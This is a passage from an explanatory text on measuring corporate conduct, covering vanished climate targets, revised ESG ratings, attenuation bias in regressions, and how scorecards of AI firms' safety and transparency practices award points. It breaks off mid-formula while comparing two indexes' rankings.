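A company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as a company that discloses everything. Dropping the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results, but anyone ranking individual companies would need to separate the two groups. The damage figures are Trucost's modelled estimates, so a pollutant that a company eliminated without reporting it could still count as hidden damage.

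### Climate targets that vanished

The airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but its financial statements for that year didn't mention it. The company had replaced it with targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). A researcher who looked up Finnair's current targets in 2021 would not have known there was an earlier one to check.

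Studying only the firms, plants or promises that remain in the data causes survivorship bias. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, measured how much of it there could be in climate targets. They took 1,041 companies that had reported a target ending in 2020 to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate data, and looked up what happened to each target:

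| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Vanished | 320 | 30.7% |

A target vanished if the company had not yet met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due.

In round numbers, out of every 100 targets, companies met 60, missed 9 and went silent on 31. The success rate depends on what the researcher does with the 31:

- Leaving them out gives 60 ÷ 69, or 87 percent.
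- Counting them all as missed gives 60 ÷ 100, or 60 percent.
- Counting them all as met gives 91 ÷ 100, or 91 percent.

Many of the silent companies still disclosed their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could check whether those with targets set in total tonnes had met them. They calculated that 63.2 percent had missed, compared with only 12 percent of companies that reported a final result. If the 63.2 percent applies to all 31 silent targets, about 11 were met and the overall success rate was roughly 71 percent. Silence is therefore a strong warning sign, but over a third of the silent companies they could check had met their targets. Some, like Finnair, had set new targets for later years.

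Even 60 percent may be too high. If a company met one target and dropped another without announcing it, the study counts it as a success. A target also counts as met if the company's last report on it showed full progress, even if that report came years before 2020 and the company's emissions rose again afterwards. And the study excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP, on the grounds that their exits probably had outside business causes. If there were 5 such companies for every 100 in the study, the success rate could be anywhere from 57 to 91 percent.

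Vanished targets can also distort comparisons between industries. In the energy industry, 39 percent of companies had targets that vanished, the highest share of any industry, but only two companies reported missing their targets. Counting only the reported failures therefore makes the industry look reliable.

News coverage and ratings don't supply the missing data. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports disclosed the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. Environmental scores from MSCI and ASSET4 rose after companies announced targets but generally didn't fall when companies missed them, so a researcher using those scores would still give companies most or all of the credit for targets they missed.

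Jiang and colleagues argued that their findings supported a rule that would make companies disclose their targets and yearly progress to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. In June 2026, the SEC proposed withdrawing its climate disclosure rules (*Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*).

### Plants that close

The Department of Energy notes that the law behind the voluntary registry listed plant closings among the reductions companies could report. Closing a plant reduces a company's emissions but doesn't show that the company runs its other plants more carefully.

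Suppose a company has three plants that each emit 100 tonnes. It closes one, and the other two take over some of its work and emit 105 tonnes each. The company's total falls by 30 percent, from 300 to 210, although emissions rose at both remaining plants. If a competitor takes over the rest of the work, some of the emissions the company appears to have cut have moved to the competitor.

Closures can also make a whole industry's conduct look better than it is. If four plants emit 10 kilograms per tonne of product and a fifth emits 60, the average is 20. When the fifth closes, the average falls to 10, even though no plant has changed its conduct. Researchers should report closures separately from changes at plants that stayed open, and find out where the production went.

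### Rating histories that change

A researcher who downloads old ESG scores may not get the scores that investors saw at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found this by comparing two downloads of Refinitiv's ratings, made in September 2018 and September 2020. Both covered the same companies from 2011 to 2017.

Refinitiv had changed its method in April 2020 and applied the new method to past years as well. It introduced different weights for each industry, and changed how it scored companies that didn't answer yes-or-no questions. An unanswered question had previously earned half a point, but now it earned nothing. Take two companies and ten such questions:

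| | "Yes" | "No" | No answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company J | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Company K | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

J used to rank above K and now ranks below it, even for years that ended long before the change.

The median score in the real data fell by 18 percent, and the median environmental score by 44 percent. Only 70 percent of the scores in the top tenth of the old version were also in the top tenth of the new one.

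The revision also changed the relationship between scores and stock returns. In the 2018 version, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not go on to earn higher returns. In the 2020 version, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned that extra return by following the ratings, because the revised scores didn't exist at the time.

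Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that companies with high returns in a given year tended to have their environmental and social scores for that year revised upwards relative to other companies' scores. They suspect a commercial motive, since investors are more likely to buy ratings that seem to predict returns. A spokesperson for the rating company rejected the study's claims, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. The downloads show that the scores changed, but not why. Giving no points for unanswered questions could have produced the same pattern by accident if companies that answered more questions also had higher returns.

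The changes continued after 2020. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86 percent of the historical scores changed, mostly by small amounts, although the underlying data had changed for only 6 percent. Refinitiv ranks companies against one another, so a correction to one company's data can move the scores of many others.

The underlying data can change a lot over longer periods. In a download from November 2019, the companies' direct emissions for 2011 to 2017 added up to 24.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By February 2021 the total for the same years was 31.0 billion, mainly because Refinitiv had filled in missing figures.

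Companies also seem to have responded to the new scoring method. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) found that the companies with the largest drops in score later improved their scores, for instance by publishing sustainability reports and setting up committees. There are signs that this trend began before the change, so the new method may not explain all of the improvement.

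### Databases that grow

In the ratings that Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared, the number of companies with a score rose from 3,244 in 2011 to 5,962 in 2017. Growth like this can create a trend in average scores even if no company's score changes.

Suppose all the original companies stay in the database and average 60 points on a fixed scale, while the 2,718 newcomers average 40. The overall average falls from 60 to about 51, which looks like a decline in corporate responsibility.

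If the agency ranks companies against one another, the original companies appear to improve instead. A company at the 50th percentile of the original group rises to the 73rd percentile without changing its conduct if every newcomer ranks below it.

### Remedies and what they assume

A researcher can study a **fixed cohort** by listing the firms or plants that exist at the start and following all of them to the end. This prevents newcomers from creating a false trend, but it works only if the researcher can find out what happened to those that left. It also can't describe firms that entered later. A common mistake is to keep only the firms with complete data for every year. In the study of climate targets, that would remove the 31 silent companies out of every 100 and produce the misleading 87 percent again.

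Archived, dated copies show what a rating or promise was before anyone revised it. Refinitiv began selling such data in January 2021, possibly in response to an early version of Berg, Fabisik and Sautner's paper. Researchers can also save their own downloads and copies of companies' published targets. If the copy is complete, the original version is right for a study of investors, which depends on what they knew at the time. For a study of conduct, a later correction may be closer to the truth, so it is worth running the analysis on both versions.

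**Selection models.** These use what is known about all firms to correct for who reports. In the simplest kind, each reporting firm also stands in for similar firms that are silent. Suppose an industry has 40 large firms and 60 small ones:

| | Firms | Firms that report | Average cut among those reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| Small | 60 | 12 | 2% |

The average cut among the 48 reporting firms is 8 percent. Weighting each group by its true size gives (40 × 10 + 60 × 2) ÷ 100, or 5.2 percent. But this assumes that small firms that don't report cut their emissions as much as those that do, which is doubtful if firms choose not to report because they are doing badly.

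More elaborate selection models allow firms that don't report to differ from those that do in ways the researcher can't observe. To work well, these models need an instrument for reporting, such as a reminder letter that a registry sends to randomly chosen firms. Without one, they rely on the same kind of statistical assumption as Potoski and Prakash's study of certificates, which can't be checked.

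**Bounds.** A researcher can also calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about the missing cases, as in the range of 60 to 91 percent above. This requires no theory about why firms didn't report, but the range is often wide unless the researcher adds an assumption to narrow it. For example, if the firms that didn't report met their targets no more often than the firms that reported, the upper limit falls from 91 to 87 percent. For a quantity with no natural maximum, such as tonnes of emissions, the researcher has to choose a plausible limit.

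Bounds are particularly useful for comparing groups. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets vanished:

| | Met | Missed | Vanished | Success if vanished targets are left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | 425 | 69 | 256 | 86% | 57–91% |
| No mandatory disclosure | 208 | 19 | 64 | 92% | 71–93% |

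The ranges overlap, so these figures alone can't show which group did better. If companies in both groups met 37 percent of their vanished targets, as the check on silent companies suggests, the success rates would be 69 percent in countries with mandatory disclosure and 80 percent in the others. The rates would be equal if companies in the mandatory-disclosure countries had met about 67 percent of their vanished targets and the others still met 37 percent. A researcher could check a sample of the mandatory-disclosure companies to see whether 67 percent is plausible.

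## Estimating whether extra effort pays when the measure is faulty

To find out whether extra effort pays, most researchers regress a firm's profit or stock returns on some measure of its conduct. The slope is the extra profit that goes with one more point of measured conduct. Random error in the measure makes the slope too small. Error that is related to profit can produce a slope even if conduct has no effect.

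### How random error shrinks the estimate

Take a rating that contains only random error:

rating = conduct + error

profit = b × conduct + other influences

The regression slope is the covariance of rating and profit divided by the variance of the rating. Random error has no connection with profit, so it leaves the covariance at b × the variance of conduct. But it does add to the variance of the rating, so

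estimated slope = b × variance of conduct ÷ (variance of conduct + variance of error)

The fraction that multiplies b is the rating's reliability. It is always below 1, so the estimate is closer to zero than b, a bias called attenuation.

Researchers can't observe the variance of true conduct, but they can estimate it with a second rating. If two ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each. ESG ratings have an average correlation of 0.54, so a study using one of them would find 54 percent of the true effect. If a point of conduct really adds $2 million to profit, the study would report $1.08 million.

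Control variables make attenuation worse. If firm size accounts for 30 percent of the variation in conduct, controlling for size removes that part of the signal but leaves all the noise. A reliability of 0.54 then drops to 0.45.

If journals prefer significant results, published estimates can overstate an effect even when a noisy measure attenuates it. Researchers therefore can't safely argue, as they sometimes do, that noise makes their findings conservative because the true effect must be larger. Suppose the true slope is 0.10, attenuation reduces it to 0.054, and the standard error is 0.05. An estimate has to exceed 0.098 to be significantly positive, and the estimates that do so average about 0.13, which is more than the true slope.

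### Using a second rating to remove the error

A second rating can also serve as an instrument. In the same example, where the reliability is 0.54 and the true effect is $2 million, profit rises by $1.08 million and rating A rises by 0.54 points for each extra point on rating B. Dividing $1.08 million by 0.54 gives $2 million, the true effect. The method works because B's errors reduce both numbers by the same proportion, and A's errors are unrelated to B.

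Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, applied this to seven agencies' ratings of 1,297 firms between 2015 and 2020. They corrected each agency's rating with those of the others, and estimated the link with stock returns over the following month:

| Rating | Ordinary slope | Corrected slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainalytics | 0.023 | 0.038 | 1.6 |
| S&P Global | 0.011 | 0.019 | 1.8 |
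| MSCI | 0.012 | 0.024 | 2.0 |
| Refinitiv | 0.007 | 0.021 | 3.0 |
| ISS | 0.009 | 0.026 | 3.0 |
| Truvalue Labs | 0.001 | 0.065 | 95.1 |
| Moody's | −0.003 | 0.021 | −7.0 |

The last two ratios mean little because the ordinary slopes are close to zero. Across all the agencies and three monthly horizons, the median ratio was 2.1. It was 1.9 when the outcome was return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital).

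A researcher with at least two instruments can test whether they produce the same estimate. If they don't, at least one is invalid. Berg and colleagues dropped instruments until the rest agreed, and nearly always had to drop Moody's. They think the most likely reason is that its errors resemble those of other agencies. Moody's also had the highest average correlation with the other ratings, so a rating that correlates highly with others isn't necessarily a good instrument.

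They also simulated data with a true effect of 0.5 and one rating much noisier than the other three. The noisy rating alone gave an estimate of 0.06, a simple average of all four gave 0.31, and the correction gave 0.53. So correction works much better than averaging when the errors are random and independent.

If agencies share errors that are unrelated to profit, the correction removes only part of the bias. Suppose conduct has a variance of 1 and each rating's error has a variance of 0.85, of which 0.35 is common to both ratings. The ratings now correlate at 0.73, although their reliability is still 0.54. The corrected estimate of a $2 million effect is therefore $1.48 million.

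### Do higher-rated companies earn higher returns?

*Drawing Up the Bill* (Krüger, Alves and van Dijk, 2025), a larger study that also used seven agencies' ratings, examined more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020. It found very little evidence of any link with returns, which left almost no effect to correct. Random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sample was very large and, for a small effect, a reliability of 0.54 reduces statistical power about as much as losing 46 percent of the sample. The periods studied may matter more, since green stocks did unusually well between 2015 and 2020. Berg and colleagues note that other researchers attribute this to growing concern about the climate and to money flowing into ESG funds.

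Stock returns are also an odd test of whether effort pays. If investors like responsible companies, they bid up the share price and accept lower returns afterwards. Berg and colleagues expect the link between responsibility and returns to turn negative once they have longer data. A negative link could then mean that responsible companies benefit by raising money more cheaply.

### When the error contains profit

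The correction can fail badly if profitable firms get better ratings because they are profitable. Let true conduct have no effect on profit, and let two agencies each produce

rating = conduct + 0.5 × profit + independent noise

Conduct and profit each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of a rating and profit | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |
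| Variance of a rating | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Covariance of the two ratings | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary estimate | 0.50 ÷ 1.50 | 0.33 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.50 ÷ 1.25 | 0.40 |
| True effect | | 0 |

The ordinary regression shows an effect that doesn't exist, and the correction makes it larger. Using the second rating removes only the noise that the two agencies don't share, but profit influences both ratings.

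The correction raises the estimate even more when the ratings are noisier. If noise lowers the correlation between the ratings to 0.54, the ordinary estimate falls to 0.22 while the corrected one stays at 0.40. The correction then nearly doubles the estimate, much as it did in Berg and colleagues' data. An increase of that size shows that the ratings contain independent noise, but not that conduct affects profit.

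Testing the instruments against each other may not help either. A third rating contaminated to the same degree would also give 0.40, so the test would show no disagreement. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but call it a "knife-edge" case, because the errors have to match exactly. If the third rating contained only 0.2 of profit, it would give 0.18, and a large enough sample would expose the difference. But a rating that contained 0.45 of profit would give 0.37, which is hard to tell from 0.40 without a lot of data.

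*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) concludes from the correction that ESG ratings contain a real signal. The ratings do seem to share something that was associated with higher returns in those years, but comparing ratings with one another can't show whether it is good conduct.

### How profit gets into the measure

If analysts admire companies for making money, several agencies may have the same rater effect. Profitable companies, like large ones, can also afford more staff to answer questionnaires.

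Later revisions to scores can also distort the estimate. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner linked Refinitiv's rewritten scores to stock returns. Liang (2021) notes in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”* that the revisions were also associated with companies' profitability and sales growth, although the direction varied between parts of the score.

Profit can also distort measures based on physical quantities. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells a million units at $100 each, and each unit costs $90. It then raises its price to $110, while its emissions and the number of units sold stay the same. Its profit doubles from $10 million to $20 million, and its emissions per million dollars of sales fall from 1,000 tonnes to 909. A researcher using that ratio would conclude that the company became both cleaner and more profitable, when it only raised its price. Dividing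 emissions by units produced avoids this error.

The rating itself may also affect the outcome. Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, reports that funds and stock returns take 15 to 18 months to absorb a change in an MSCI rating. If investors buy a stock because its rating rose, returns will follow the rating even if the rating is wrong. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* describes a way to isolate this effect. After buying KLD's parent company in 2010, MSCI changed its method, which raised or lowered some companies' ratings without any change in their conduct, so any investor response to those changes was a response to the rating alone.

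### Checks for contamination

Researchers can check whether this year's rating is associated with profit from earlier years. Later conduct can't have caused earlier profit, so a strong association suggests that profit influenced the rating, that profitable firms can afford to do more, or that something else, such as good management, affects both.

Studies can also control for earlier profit. When Berg and colleagues added the previous year's return on equity to their regressions, the corrected slopes fell by 26 to 41 percent for the six agencies with usable estimates. Part of the original link may therefore have come from firms that were already profitable. But some decline would be expected even if conduct does raise profit, because the control also removes any benefit already reflected in the previous year's profit.

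The best instrument comes from a source whose errors are unrelated to the firm's profitability. For example, readings from a pollution monitor could help correct a rating based on company reports.

### What pooled studies find with different measures

Most meta-analyses find a small positive link between conduct and financial performance, but its size varies with the measures used. Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, pooled 52 studies and found the link stronger when researchers measured conduct with reputation indices than with other indicators. Contamination would produce this pattern, because people who judge a company's reputation usually know whether it is making money. But a good reputation may also bring in customers, so the pattern doesn't prove contamination.

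TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008) gives the overall correlation between social and financial performance as 0.36 after correction for error. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of each measure's reliability. In the example where conduct has no effect, a rating correlates with profit at 0.41. A researcher who took the agreement between the two ratings as their reliability would raise this to 0.45.

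Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, in *Does it pay to be good and does it matter*, found a mean correlation of only 0.13 across 251 studies, and a lower one in the most recent decade. In *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015), Orlitzky found that average correlations in economics, finance and accounting journals were about half those in journals on social issues in management.

The results for environmental conduct are harder to reconcile. Albertini (2013), in *Does Environmental Management Improve Financial Performance?*, pooled 52 studies and found that the link depended on how researchers measured both sides of it. Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues (2018), in *Economic development matters*, analysed 893 estimates from 142 studies, and compared their findings with Albertini's and with earlier reviews by Horváthová (2010) and by Dixon-Fowler and colleagues (2013):

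| Meta-analysis | Which measure of conduct gives the stronger link? | Which financial measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Horváthová | Procedures | – |
| Albertini | – | Accounting profit |
| Dixon-Fowler and colleagues | – | Market value or returns |
| Hang and colleagues | Outcomes such as emissions | Market value or returns |

These reviews covered different studies and used different methods, so both sides may be right. Hang and colleagues had the advantage of considering many study characteristics at once. But they tested 42 of them, and at the 5 percent level about two would appear significant by chance alone.

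*Making sense of conflicting empirical findings* (Endrikat, Guenther and Hoppe, 2014) pooled 149 studies and concluded that conduct and financial results partly influence each other. The link was stronger for firms that prevented pollution than for those that reacted to it. According to Hang and colleagues' summary, it was also weaker in studies that tried to deal with reverse causation. *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance* found that better conduct went with better financial results later, but could not confirm that better financial results went with better conduct later. Timing alone can't show which causes which, because a company's profits tend to persist. If last year's profit improved this year's rating, the rating will also predict next year's profit, even if the rating has no effect on profit.

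*How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, pooled 44 studies of American and European firms published after 2015. After correcting for publication bias, it found an average link with return on assets that was indistinguishable from zero. Attenuation could hide a modest benefit, so the thesis doesn't show that effort never pays, but the result makes it hard to argue that better ESG ratings reliably make companies more profitable.

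### What this means for the Porter hypothesis

The Porter hypothesis concerns binding rules, but writers often cite these results on voluntary effort as evidence about it. Hang and colleagues list it among the theories that predict a benefit from a firm's own environmental performance. Firms that volunteer are likely to be the ones that expect to gain, so their results may differ from those of firms that are required to act.

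In an industry of 100 firms, a cleaner process might raise profit by $1 million at each of 20 firms and lower it by $1 million at each of the other 80. The 20 would adopt it voluntarily, and an accurate study would find that it pays. If a new rule forced the other 80 to adopt it, they would lose $80 million in total, which even a perfect measure of voluntary effort would not have predicted. The rule would help those firms only if they had overlooked a profitable opportunity or if it prompted them to invent something better, as Porter and van der Linde argued.

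A finding that voluntary effort doesn't pay wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. A firm that cleans up alone may lose sales to cheaper competitors, whereas a rule raises its competitors' costs too.

To test the Porter hypothesis, researchers need to measure how strict the rules are, and those measures also contain errors. Random error shrinks the estimated effect of regulation, whether the true effect is a gain or a loss. The lack of a significant effect in Cohen and Tubb's pooled results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, both against the hypothesis and for the view that regulation is harmless. Shared error is also possible. If a survey asks managers how strict their rules are, those at struggling firms may be more likely to call them strict, which would make regulation look more costly than it is.

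## Reading the scorecards of AI firms

AI developers have no equivalent of the TRI, and no permit sets a numerical limit on the risk their models may create. People comparing these firms' safety practices mostly use scorecards, in which an outside body grades the firms on safety or transparency. Scorecards resemble ESG ratings, but their makers publish much more about how they reach the grades.

Four scorecards of AI firms are detailed enough to examine closely. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine firms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 firms on what they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,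 Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks how far 16 firms had kept promises that the White House drew up in 2023.

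| | Firms | Scored items | Evidence | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | 9 | 37 | Public documents, news, tests of models, a survey of the firms | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| Transparency Index | 13 | 100 | Firms' own reports and public documents | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| SaferAI assessment | 12 | 65 | The frameworks only | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
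| White House promises | 16 | 30 | What the firms had published by the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |

### How the raters award points

For the Safety Index, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into six domains, such as Risk Assessment and Current Harms. Seven outside experts then gave the firms letter grades in the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

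This leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Suppose one reviewer cares most about the written policy and gives Meta a C, while another cares most about the company's behaviour and gives it an F. The average is a D, the same as if both had given it a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart or calculate how well the reviewers agreed.

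The Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model (such as its training data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Many have little to do with safety, such as whether a firm discloses how much water it used in training or how it organises its staff. Even on the safety indicators, firms generally earn the point for disclosure, so a firm that publishes alarming test results scores the same as one that publishes reassuring ones.

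Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Definite commitments score higher than phrases like "may consider". The median framework scored 18 percent.

These weights affect the ranking. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, largely because it scored 38 percent on governance. Without governance, G42 falls to fifth and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Similarly, the Stanford centre that houses the Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Nothing suggests that either tie changed a score, but ESG ratings give some reason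 to check.

The White House promises cover eight areas, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. The average score was 53 percent. Apple scored 13 percent, but it had less time to act on the promises than the other firms, which had signed in 2023. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off for evidence.

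The Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) and the White House study (Wang and colleagues) each had two people score every item independently, so we can estimate how reliable the scoring was. The scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of items in the Transparency Index and 75.6 percent in the White House study. But scorers who gave out points at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed about half the time. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures are roughly 0.78 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lower figure isn't surprising, since the White House text contains promises as vague as "advancing privacy".

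### Points for signing and answering

The Safety Index has a domain for information sharing with ten indicators. Five of them are about cooperation:

- reporting under a G7 scheme
- signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- adhering to commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul
- endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe
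- answering the institute's own survey

If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, these five would make up half of the domain grade and therefore a twelfth of the overall grade. The call for a prohibition is a political position that a careful firm might reasonably reject.

A signature is weak evidence of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed a commitment at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had published one when the institute collected its evidence two years later. The institute says that firms without frameworks got a slightly higher grade for signing relevant commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". Z.ai still got a D− for safety frameworks and Mistral an F. Signing the EU code is also weak evidence of openness. Among the firms that fully signed it, Transparency Index scores ranged from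 Mistral's 18 to IBM's 95.

The White House study also rewards membership. All 16 firms earned a point for having a forum to share information, because all belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Wang and colleagues could not establish that anyone shared information about risks there, so they awarded a separate point for sharing such information. Only seven firms received it.

Some firms got points for a promise that did not apply to them. Firms had agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them. Eight of the 16 firms made no audio or image models, but all eight got full marks for this promise. It accounts for 4 of the 30 indicators, or 13 percentage points. Several firms scored 37 percent, so any of them without such models got over a third of its score from this promise.

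Replying to the institute's survey counts as an indicator in itself, and a firm's answers can also earn credit on other indicators, for example by describing a whistleblowing policy that the firm hasn't published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places with an average score of 1.83. The four firms that didn't reply averaged 0.58. For the first time, Elon Musk's company xAI didn't reply, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

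Most of that gap probably has causes other than the survey. Firms that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, and reviewers had plenty of other reasons to mark xAI down. But Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply, by 0.88 to 0.87, and a little credit for replying could easily explain the difference.

### When silence counts as zero

Wang and colleagues gave a firm a point only if they found public evidence that it had kept a promise. But only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed firms to publish anything. A firm that kept the other seven but left no public evidence would score the same on them as a firm that broke them.

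This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 firms scored zero and the average was 17 percent. Some may have had poor security, others may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves, and a few barely develop models at all.

A zero can also mean that the raters missed something. For six firms in the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched for evidence themselves and had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per firm, and the people found information that the agent had missed on 8. Combining the two searches helps, but a firm with badly organised web pages may still look more secretive than it is.

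The other seven firms wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index and averaged 54 points, while the six that the raters had to research averaged 25. Firms that write their own reports can reveal things no outsider could find, but they may also be more open to begin with. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators of things that are public by nature, such as terms of use. Firms that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller in relative terms, which suggests that writing the report adds a good deal to a firm's score.

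Firms can also raise their scores by contesting them. After firms had a chance to respond to their initial scores, the average rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Many of these changes were probably justified, since firms know their own documents best, but the process favours firms with staff to spare for it.

Refusing to take part affects firms differently. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports, but Wan and colleagues scored them anyway because of their importance. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined but got no score, so a reader who looks only at the published ranking won't see them.

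### Taking firms at their word

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify firms' individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues also take the frameworks at face value, and warn that a firm may have better safety practices than it documents or may ignore its own promises. They cite xAI, which promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

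Even a promise that a firm keeps may achieve little. A framework can earn a good mark for setting a threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a process exists, not whether it is good.

Wang and colleagues left out news reports, leaks and outside analysis so that each firm would control its own score. They also gave credit for steps that fitted a promise, even if the firm's other actions contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that its end-to-end encryption prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The Safety Index, which does use news and court cases, gave Meta a D− for Current Harms. One of its reviewers described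 Meta as "notorious" on children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding.

### Conduct the law requires

None of the four scorecards excludes conduct that the law requires. The institute gave its reviewers summaries of the relevant laws, but only as background. It says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the firms' own leadership on safety. Their scores are therefore poor measures of beyond-compliance conduct, whatever they show about safety.

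The same problem is growing in the West. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched some of their indicators to the template for that summary, and they expect the law to raise scores from 2026. Anyone who reads the scores as a measure of voluntary openness would then mistake compliance for extra effort.

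### Why the Transparency Index fell

The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Some AI firms had become much more secretive, but the raters also changed the indicators and the set of firms, and fewer firms wrote their own reports. The drop therefore doesn't measure the change in secrecy alone.

Only nine firms appear in both years. Their scores fell by an average of about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline drop of 17. The rest came from changes in which firms were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, and several of the firms that left had scored well.

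The smaller fall among the nine firms is also hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and only 9 stayed the same. Some were deliberately made harder. Firms used to earn a point for almost any clear description of what their model could do, but now they must list the abilities they specifically trained it to have.

According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web page of Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, 14 of the 19 firms contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports (74 percent), but only 7 of 23 did in 2025 (30 percent). Two of the nine firms, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped writing their own reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, which alone lowered the average of the nine by about 4 points. Part of Mistral's drop reflects a real decision, because its main model in 2024 was free to download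 and its main model in 2025 was not.

The clearest evidence of greater secrecy is that firms stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. In 2025 neither firm disclosed the same fact about its new model. To measure the trend properly, researchers would have to score the same firms' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators, with the raters writing all the reports.

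### Do the scorecards agree?

Eight firms appear in both the Safety Index and the Transparency Index:

| | Safety Index | Transparency Index | Ranks | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 41 | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | 5 and 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 6 and 8 | 4 |
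| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | 7 and 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | 8 and 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For n firms without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared differences ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

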